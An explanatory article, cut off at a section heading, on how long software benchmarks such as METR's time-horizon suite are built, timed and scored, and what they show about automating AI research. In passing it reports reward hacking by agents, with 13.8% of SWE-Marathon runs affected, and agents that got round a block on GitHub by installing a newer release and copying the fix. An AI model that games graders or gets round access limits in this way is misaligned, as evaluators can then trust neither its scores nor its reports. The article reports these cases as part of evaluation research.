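# Long software engineering benchmarks as evidence on the automation of AI research: how their mix of tasks shapes the conclusion

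## What do long software benchmarks measure, and why does their mix of tasks matter?

A long software benchmark is a set of computing tasks that evaluators use to test AI systems. Some of the tasks would take a skilled person hours. Most are programming tasks, and the rest usually involve machine learning or computer security. Forecasters, engineers and company executives treat the results as evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research.

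The best-known results come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and what risks follow. In March 2025, METR published a graph of the length of task that successive models could complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* recounts that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who see the graph as a sign that human-level AI is close, and worriers who see it as a sign of catastrophe. The graph measures only success on a particular collection of tasks, and most disputes about its meaning concern what that collection contains.

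### Agents, benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The benchmarks discussed here test agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools so that they can take many steps towards a goal. An agent often attempts each task several times. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says that models usually do badly on a benchmark at first, then improve until scores reach 100% or level off lower because of errors in the tasks. Since the tasks in one benchmark tend to be of similar difficulty, it stops being informative within a few years. Comparing a 2017 model with a 2025 model then relies on intuition, because the two were scored on different tests.

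METR's solution was to measure every task by how long it takes people. A human baseline is a timed attempt by a skilled person at a benchmark task, and METR uses the successful attempts to set the task's length. METR chose time because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, as it explained in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the announcement of the method. Human time also predicted success well. Models from early 2025 completed almost all tasks that take people under four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that take more than about four hours.

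An agent's time horizon is the point on that scale where its predicted success falls to a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. If an agent's 50% horizon is two hours, METR's fitted curve predicts an even chance that it will complete a task that takes a person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months.

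### What the tasks look like

The original suite held 170 tasks, and Kwa and colleagues give examples of different lengths. One of the shortest asks which of four files, "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" or "run.md", is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. In a nine-minute task, the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour asks for a Python script that converts data from one format to another, using conversion rules the agent must infer from example files. One of the longest, at about eight hours, gives the agent a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. The agent must rewrite parts of it to run on a graphics processor, aiming for a thirtyfold speedup while preserving all its functionality.

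The tasks range from quiz questions to work a firm might pay for. Kwa and colleagues judge that the shortest tasks that could be economically useful projects on their own take around an hour.

Models have since become too capable for the suite to measure reliably. METR had already enlarged it once, but by May 2026 it was warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced METR's next revision that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

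### Why evaluators chose software

Evaluators who care about AI research have mostly tested agents on software rather than directly on research, and Rein gave three reasons for this in the AXRP interview. The dangers that most concern METR depend on ability in software engineering, security and AI research. AI developers also concentrate on these fields, so progress appears there early. Finally, software is easy to score, because a program can check whether code works, while nobody can write one that reliably checks whether a short story is good.

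Automatic scoring matters because each model is tested so many times. METR runs an agent six times on each task, which comes to roughly a thousand runs per model, and no panel of experts could grade that many research projects for every new release.

Software is also a reasonable place to look for evidence about AI research, because much of that research consists of writing and repairing code. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* describes METR's suite as a sample of the kinds of task that could help agents assist in AI research. A few tasks in the suite closely resemble actual AI research. In one, the agent receives a neural network with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) and has to restore them. Machine-learning engineers need about eight hours to do decently at this task.

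Automatic grading has a drawback, because developers can also train models on tasks that a program can grade, by rewarding the model whenever the program reports success. Rein, a main author on the horizon paper, concedes this in a January note (METR, 2026). To build gradable tasks that do not overstate the models' abilities at all, he writes, evaluators would have to make more realistic training exercises than the AI companies do, "which is hard". He also accepts a related objection, that a focus on software overstates what models can do elsewhere, but replies that the training methods may be general enough to work on other kinds of tasks once developers apply them there. Whether they will is still an open question.

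### What a two-hour horizon means

MIT Technology Review once called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. METR corrects the usual mistakes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements. A two-hour horizon can illustrate these mistakes.

In a two-hour time horizon, the two hours are how long a person would need for the task, used as a measure of its difficulty. They are not how long the agent can work on its own. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go and have less to look up. Short tasks also don't add up to a long horizon. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where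 each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The horizon applies to tasks in software, machine learning and security, not to every job that takes two hours. Horizons for other kinds of work can differ. The METR note from January reports fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, because models perceived the screen poorly. The note puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, at about two minutes for making a cup of coffee in the physical world.

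The two hours also refer to the time a newcomer to the project would need. METR hires skilled professionals for its baselines, with about five years' experience on average, but they don't know the particular project. METR therefore suggests thinking of what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a small set of issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times. At those ratios, a maintainer would need about 7 to 24 minutes to do two hours of a contractor's work.

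Even for suitable tasks, a model's 50% horizon doesn't show that work of that length can be delegated to it. According to METR's January note, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot. In the original paper, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% made the horizons four to six times shorter.

### How the mix enters the number

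The task mix is the share of each kind and length of task in a benchmark or a real job. Any average taken across the tasks depends on this mix. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of the tasks that a program can check and on 20% of those that need an expert's judgement. It would pass 83% of the tasks on a benchmark with nine checkable tasks for every one that needs judgement. The same agent would succeed on only 55% of the tasks in a job split evenly between the two kinds.

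A time horizon also depends on the mix of tasks, because tasks that take people equally long can differ enormously in difficulty for a machine. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If METR had collected more of the tasks that GPT-5 always solves, the horizon would have been longer. Kwa and colleagues note that a draw of easy or hard tasks shifts the estimates for all models together, so they trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon.

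The sample of tasks can also be small. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons of leading models rose through the range from one to four hours in 2025, and that the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. The suite has since grown, and a re-analysis by Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, covers 228 tasks and 26 models. It finds that between two and 30 minutes, extra human time hardly makes a task harder for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

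### From a score to a claim about research

Anyone who uses a benchmark like METR's to draw conclusions about the pace of AI research makes three inferences, often without separating them. The first is from the benchmark's tasks to software work in general, the second is from software work to research tasks, and the third is from automating research tasks to faster research. The mix of tasks affects each inference differently.

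Generalizing from the benchmark to all software work assumes that its tasks resemble what programmers do all day. METR deliberately made its tasks self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, to be fair to both people and agents. Ordinary work involves vague goals, colleagues, and code that has built up over time. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning how many such features each one has, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. They also found that agents were improving at a similar rate on both. The evidence for rapid improvement in software is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular level of ability, at least within the range of messiness the suite covers.

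Two observations from outside METR's suite suggest that the range is too narrow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked why agents that could do roughly hour-long tasks had not automated more real work, when most emails take less than an hour to write. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success. Price should be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours, and the January note from METR acknowledges that it is unclear why price failed to predict success.

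Research involves a good deal of software work, but also decisions that no test suite can check, such as which question to pursue next. The larger the share of such decisions, the weaker the evidence that software benchmarks provide about automating research. Early signs from METR's revised suite suggest that agents are weaker at these decisions. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

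Company data support the same conclusion, though the size of the gap is disputable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Its benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates are reconstructed from a general index of model capability, whereas METR's own horizons come from direct tests, so converting the index into horizons may account for part of the gap.

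Even if agents take over many research tasks, research may not speed up in proportion. If coding takes up half of a project's time and agents reduce that half to nothing, the project finishes at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. People also spend time working with the agents. METR warned in its January note that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. To convert a time horizon into a speedup, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and coding by hand, but benchmarks in which agents work alone don't record this.

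METR therefore looked beyond time horizons when it assessed acceleration at the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR's researchers extensive access to internal evidence for the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the report's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

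That is the most direct evidence so far that automation is speeding up research, but outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, and even people who saw the redacted material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. One of the measures used for the doubling was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes by combining scores from many benchmarks, so that part of the finding also depends on a mix of tasks.

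## How are long software tasks made, timed and scored?

The mix of tasks in a benchmark depends on practical decisions about which task ideas to accept, how to score the tasks and how much to spend on timing people doing them. METR's original suite is a good example because METR has published its rules for task authors as well as its results.

The 170 tasks came from three collections. The largest is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. They added the seven tasks of RE-Bench, which are open-ended machine-learning problems of eight hours each, and 66 single-step tasks called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), which take between one and 30 seconds, such as the question about which file is a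 shell script.

GPT-3 failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, so METR wrote the much shorter SWAA tasks to include some that early models could do and extend the trend back to 2019. To avoid tailoring the tasks to any model, METR drafted 71 without testing a model on them. It then dropped five that more than one human tester had failed.

### Which ideas become tasks

Some HCAST tasks came from outside METR. According to the *Introduction* to its guide for task authors, METR offered $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task. It paid more than $100,000 before closing the scheme to new submissions in November 2024. In its *Desiderata*, METR asked for tasks of six to eight hours and ruled out any over 40 hours. A program had to be able to score the result, and no solution could be available online. METR also preferred tasks that an agent could do by writing code and typing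 commands on a single machine, with no human participant.

The guide lists unsuitable task ideas with a substitute for each. Building a video game is unsuitable because someone would have to play it to score it, so METR suggests building a payment system that must pass automated tests. Training a ten-billion-parameter language model from scratch needs too much hardware, so the agent adapts an existing model of that size to run on consumer hardware. Instead of talking a pretend victim into sending bitcoin, the agent sets up a fake website. Each substitute stays close to the original subject but removes something that is awkward to test and common in AI research: a person's opinion, an expensive experiment or a conversation.

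METR also wanted at most one large difficult step per task, and it asked task authors to split a long task wherever it divides cleanly in two. Without this rule, an agent that can do 95 parts of a 100-part task but gets stuck on an early one would fail the whole task until it mastered that part, and then its score would jump. But splitting projects up also removes the work of making the parts fit together, which is part of what makes real projects hard.

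Cost also affects the mix of tasks. Few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, partly to make human baselines cheaper, according to Kwa and colleagues. A tester who ruins a task in the seventh hour provides no usable completion time. None of the tasks involves working with or against other agents, and few require the agent to ration a limited resource.

A finished task consists of written instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. METR wanted someone other than the task's author to attempt it with the same tools an agent would have. For tasks that take too long to test in full, METR's *Quality Assurance* page says the tester could instead read the instructions, look through the files, sketch an approach and estimate how long the task would take.

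Many tasks are variants of each other, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR groups them into task families and gives each member of a large family less weight, so that near-duplicates don't dominate the result. The 97 HCAST tasks formed 46 families. In March 2026, the enlarged suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families (METR, 2026), so it contains far fewer distinct problems than tasks.

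### Timing people

METR's testers work in the same computing environment as the agents. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It pays them bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than other testers. For the original suite, it used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of their 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

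METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one tester takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary mean is two and a half. David Rein explained in the AXRP interview that some people take much longer than others, and that METR doesn't want the slowest tester to dominate the estimate. METR estimates in its January note that ordinary means would raise the average times by only about 25%.

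Leaving out the failed attempts may matter more. METR left them out because testers often failed when they got bored, were busy or lacked the expertise, and such failures are weak evidence of how hard a task is for a machine. The pay also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, since they expected to earn more on the next task. But counting only successes under a time limit makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of one task that takes people between one and ten hours and another that takes them between one and 100. If testers stopped at about eight hours, both tasks would have about the same measured length.

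Kwa and colleagues say that their times for long tasks, on which often fewer than half of the testers succeeded, are probably too low. If so, METR has understated what models can do. Kwa and colleagues also scored the testers the way they score models, and found a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR was paying the testers for up to eight hours a task. They consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme, so a model that passes it has not necessarily overtaken skilled professionals.

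On short tasks, much of the time people take has little to do with the problem itself. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This could help explain Fithian's finding that, among tasks of two to 30 minutes, those that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI.

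For RE-Bench, METR set a time limit of eight hours and measured how well testers could score. It used the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for agents. These testers could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

### Tasks that nobody finished

METR had no usable human baseline for 21 tasks in the original suite, so it estimated their lengths from the trial runs that checked whether each task worked and from the times for similar tasks.

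The *Notes*, written by an HCAST task author, describe how weak such an estimate can be. Nobody completed a baseline of the author's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by the author's own trial tester. The author and the tester both earned more if that number was higher. The author says they were honest about it but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

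At the time, these errors made little difference to the trend. When the same author repeated METR's analysis with only the measured tasks, the forecast hardly changed. One likely reason is that most of the estimated tasks were too hard for any model to solve, and a task that every model fails affects the result about equally whether its length is 15 hours or 25.

That does not hold for newer models, which solve many of the longest tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved 14 of them at least once. METR has measured human completion times for only six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its original suite, and for only five of the 31 in the enlarged suite (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A systematic error in the estimates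 for the other 26 could make progress look faster or slower than it is. METR's January note raises this possibility for the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Money is the main reason for the gap. In a reply to the *Notes*, a co-author of the METR paper put the cost of human baselines at more than $150,000, not counting task bounties or infrastructure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If half the attempts failed, each usable time would cost at least $16,000. Lee also doubts that METR could find experienced programmers for the job, since many of them would have to leave their regular work for weeks. Rein said in the AXRP interview that creating tasks was more expensive and difficult than timing people on them.

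### Running the agents

METR turns a language model into an agent with a scaffold, software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The original study's basic scaffold ran one command at a time. METR used a more elaborate scaffold for o1, an OpenAI model that struggled with tools. At each step, o1 wrote a plan, proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and then graded all six. The scaffold ran the command with the highest grade.

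For each new model, METR now chooses a scaffold by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks. The options include commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex. METR fixes any spurious failures at this stage, then runs the model on the main suite. When METR moved its tasks to different testing software, two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse, probably because they were sensitive to changes in the scaffold or the prompts.

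METR now gives each agent six attempts per task, down from about eight in the original study. Every run has limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. METR checks afterwards that the model had enough tokens, because a model that hits the limit may fail a task it could otherwise have completed. It then turns each score into a pass or a fail. On HCAST tasks with a range of possible scores, an agent passes if it reaches the target that the human testers were aiming for.

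An agent can also pass without doing the work, which evaluators call reward hacking, for instance by finding a stored answer or exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for suspicious behaviour in the records of the runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. Because of these checks and the inevitable restarts, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, even though the runs should take about a day.

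### Four other ways to get long tasks

Other groups have obtained long tasks in different ways. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* draws on real pull requests, which are changes that developers submit to a shared codebase. In *ProgramBench*, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of very large projects that engineers wrote by hand. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) consists of the hardest tasks from an initial pool of more than a thousand.

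| Benchmark | Tasks | Size of a task | Best published score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior SWE-Bench | 100 | One or more real pull requests | 39.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | Snorkel AI |
| ProgramBench | 200 | From small command-line tools to large programs such as FFmpeg, which processes video | No program fully rebuilt (launch results) | *ProgramBench* |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 40 to 400 hours for an expert (estimated) | Under 30% (June 2026) | Desai and colleagues |
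| LongCLI-Bench | 20 | More than 1,000 minutes for an expert, on average | 16.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Feng and colleagues |

These scores are hard to compare, because the benchmarks contain different work and define success differently.

Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the Senior SWE-Bench research, described its method in a talk, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026). The tasks come from 12 open-source projects and cover new features, migrations, bugs and slow code. Snorkel AI looks for changes by developers who know the project very well, and sometimes combines several changes into one task. The instructions resemble a product manager's message, describing the desired result but not how to achieve it. Because fixed tests would fail many good solutions to such a request, a second agent reads each solution and writes tests to fit it, following an expert's recipe. Another model judges the quality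 of the code.

This method includes design decisions that most benchmarks leave out, but not the decision about whether a feature is worth building, because a developer has already made it. It also leaves out projects that developers abandoned, which are common in research.

Snorkel AI's results suggest how much these design decisions matter. At the time of the talk, no agent had met the full standard of correctness and code quality on about half of the tasks, although at least one agent had passed the basic tests of behaviour on most of those. With much fuller instructions, which still withheld the exact solution, agents solved all but about five of the 100 tasks. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out what to do, and a benchmark with detailed instructions removes that part. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 61.8% of the tasks on the "basic solve rate" (Snorkel AI, 2026), which ignores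 code quality, but only the 39.3% shown in the table when the code must also be acceptable. The quality standard is lenient, requiring roughly better than a D on a scale from A to F.

ProgramBench gives the agent a working program and its documentation, but not the source code. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way, and automated tests compare its behaviour with the original's. In the launch results, the best of nine models passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. The agent chooses the program's structure, so the benchmark covers large-scale design, which bug-fixing benchmarks mostly miss. It doesn't cover maintaining existing code, and the agent never has to decide what the program should do, because it can run the original to find out.

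ProgramBench includes some programs that METR's rules would have excluded. METR advised task authors against asking for a Python interpreter, because Python's source code is public and models have probably trained on it. ProgramBench includes the interpreter for PHP, another widely used open-source language. The low scores suggest that models can't do well from memory alone, but if scores rise, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from memorised code.

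The SWE-Marathon tasks are closer to what a team might do over several weeks. One is to translate Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many computers, into a different programming language, and another is to build a chat service like Slack. Agents use an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues usually had leading agents attempt it about three times and had another agent look for ways to cheat. They still found reward hacking in 13.8% of 1,300 runs. The expert hours are the task authors' estimates, so they have the same weakness as the times for METR's longest tasks.

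Thirteen of the 20 SWE-Marathon tasks involve reproducing or extending existing software or imitating an existing product. Five more are machine-learning projects, such as training a language model that must fit in 32 megabytes. These come closest to AI research, but they too have targets that a program can check. A high score on SWE-Marathon would show that agents can pursue a fixed target through weeks' worth of work, but not that they can choose a good target themselves.

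The tasks in LongCLI-Bench come from 958 university assignments and 50 research and engineering workflows. Feng and colleagues ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on them and inspected the results by hand. Codex did well on most of the homework and many larger projects, so they discarded the tasks it could do, which removed routine work. They also discarded tasks that were hard to grade consistently, which removed much of the work that needs judgement.

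The best score on the remaining 20 tasks therefore shows how agents do on a small selection of tasks that Codex failed. An average over all the original tasks would have been much higher, so the score is a misleading measure of how much programming work agents can do. The selection is still useful for studying where agents fail, and Feng and colleagues found that most attempts stalled before they were 30% complete. METR's suite has a milder form of the same bias. METR wrote in its January note that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years.

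### How a benchmark wears out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test for coding agents. It has 500 tasks from large open-source projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. In a typical task, the agent has to fix a bug that a user once reported. OpenAI selected the tasks from an older benchmark, keeping those that seemed clear and that a program could check.

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* recounts that by 2026 models had scored close to 100% on SWE-bench and its variants. In February, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, this was because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

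The first fault, called contamination, raises scores because a model can remember an answer instead of working it out. Faulty tests lower scores, but the two faults don't simply cancel out. If a test accepts only the original developer's fix for a bug, a model that remembers that fix will pass, while a model that finds a different correct fix will fail. Among high-scoring models, a better score may then reflect better memory.

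Scores are also harder to compare because practical problems led evaluators to leave out different tasks. Epoch AI left out 16 of the 500 tasks because they didn't run reliably on its computers, for example when a test needed internet access. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When leading models are only a few points apart, leaving out different tasks can change their order.

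Private tasks offer some protection against contamination, but they are expensive to make, and METR has few. Only 32 of the 170 tasks in its original analysis were HCAST tasks that METR classed as fully private, meaning that as far as it knew, neither the problem nor the solution was public. The *Notes* point out that METR could not have known if a contributor had reused the same ideas elsewhere.

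Snorkel AI keeps half of its tasks private and takes its pull requests from February 2026 or later, after most models' training data ended. The dates will protect the benchmark only until developers train models on newer data. Snorkel AI also blocked access to GitHub, where the original solutions were, but some agents cheated during the tests by installing a newer release of the software and copying the fix from it. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* page reports that the company removed five tasks from the score as a result.

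Repairs like this keep a benchmark usable but make its scores harder to compare over time. In July, Claude Fable 5 led Senior SWE-Bench with 29.1%. The leaderboard now lists the same model at 34.7%, so the increase must come from changes to the tasks, scoring or settings.

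## How do pass rates become a time horizon?

After an agent has attempted every task, METR has a list of its passes and failures and the time each task takes a human. To turn this list into a time horizon, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. Several analysts repeated this step in 2026 with different assumptions, and their results help separate the effect of the agents' performance from the effect of the choice of curve.

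### The success curve

Kwa and colleagues model the probability p that an agent completes a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person. METR estimates the other two numbers, h and β, separately for each agent. If t equals h, then t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β (beta) controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each time the length doubles, the odds of failure grow by a factor of 2^β.

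Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take an agent with an h of four hours and a β of 1. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of four hours, or one hour. Agents with the same 50% horizon but a different β would perform quite differently, as these predicted success rates show:

| β | 15-minute task | One-hour task | Four-hour task | 16-hour task | 80% horizon |
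|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 1 hour |
| 2 | 99.6% | 94% | 50% | 6% | 2 hours |

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average steepness of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length on the original suite, which corresponds to a β of about 0.87 in the formula above. At that value, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues, who reported that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon.

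If β is close to zero, human time hardly predicts success, and a time horizon means little. METR therefore excludes a benchmark from its main comparison if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. Fithian notes, for example, that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding video.

In principle, the formula also gives horizons at much higher success rates. The agent with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 would have a 99% horizon of under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

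### Fitting the curve

METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Each attempt adds a penalty, which is larger when the outcome was less likely under the curve. If the agent fails a task, the penalty is about 0.7 (−ln 0.5) when the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and about 6.9 (−ln 0.001) when it predicted 99.9%. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore affect the fit as much as many failures on hard ones.

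METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families, because near-duplicates add some information, but less than the same number of unrelated tasks. Each task in a family of n tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a task with no relatives, instead of 16 times. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR found that removing the weights changed the horizons by less than 10%.

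Repeated attempts at a task also add less information than independent attempts would, but the curve is fitted as if they were independent. Fithian calculates that if they were, an agent's attempts at a task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. Agents mostly either can or can't do a particular task, so the precision of a horizon depends much more on the number of different tasks than on the number of attempts.

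### Confidence intervals

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample by drawing new samples from it. METR draws task families at random, so that some come up several times and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks in the same way. It fits the curve again to each new sample and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval, which shows how different the horizon might have been if METR had collected other tasks of the same general kind.

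For most models, the interval runs from roughly half the estimate to twice the estimate. It is much wider when a model passes nearly every task. Cotra gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Failures are needed to locate the point where the curve drops below 50% success. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved most of the longest ones at least some of the time. If a random draw includes several copies of the task families that Opus 4.6 finds hard, the curve crosses 50% after a few hours. If the draw leaves most of them out, the curve is still above 50% at the longest task, and the horizon is where it would cross 50% if it continued in the same shape. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task METR gave the model.

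Adding long tasks makes time horizon estimates more precise. In January 2026, METR doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more in its suite. METR reports that the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times (a new estimate of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729). But even the enlarged suite was too easy for Opus 4.6, which came out soon afterwards.

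Because so few tasks are informative, a handful can substantially change a leading model's horizon. METR's March note recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose instructions or solutions were public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main cause was the removal of four machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had passed each of them in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed three every time and the fourth in 86% of its attempts. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the improvement is probably real, because the model is generally good at tasks of this type. If so, the 12-hour figure partly reflects how many such tasks the suite happens to contain.

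### Does the curve have the right shape?

The bootstrap assumes that the curve is right, so the interval doesn't account for errors in METR's calculations. METR found one such error in early 2026. Its code penalised large values of β, a technique called regularisation, so the fitted values of h and β weren't the most probable ones and all the curves were slightly too shallow.

For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than its horizon. A shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the error made the horizon too long. The error made a weak model's horizon too short, because most tasks are longer than that horizon. METR corrected the error on March 3, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. This change is small compared with the width of the intervals, but the error had made recent progress look somewhat faster than it was.

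The formula also predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but real agents occasionally do. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR's March note demonstrates this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results are strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

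METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, another used a curve that allows for more failures on easy tasks, and another averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The alternatives mostly shortened recent models' 50% horizons and lengthened their 80% horizons.

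To see which method predicts best, METR left out one task family at a time and used the rest to predict a model's results on it. The usual curve with a single steepness, β, for all models predicted best. METR's standard version, with a separate β for each model, did about as well as several of the other methods. These results give no strong reason to abandon the general shape of the curve, but they suggest that the differences in steepness between models are mostly noise.

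The 80% horizon may not be a separate measure of reliability. If every model has the same slope β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for all of them and adds no information. Even if each model has its own β, the curve has only two parameters, too few to fit its top and bottom independently. As METR acknowledged in its January note, a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

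The meaning of 80% success is also somewhat ambiguous. It could refer to success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or to the average across all tasks of that length. The second standard is harder to meet because a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten, and on the second reading they would be too long. The corrections in METR's March note mostly make them even longer. Because analysts disagree even about the direction of the error, 80% horizons are a weak basis for comparisons like Naam's between benchmark-based estimates and companies' internal figures.

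### When extra minutes don't make a task harder

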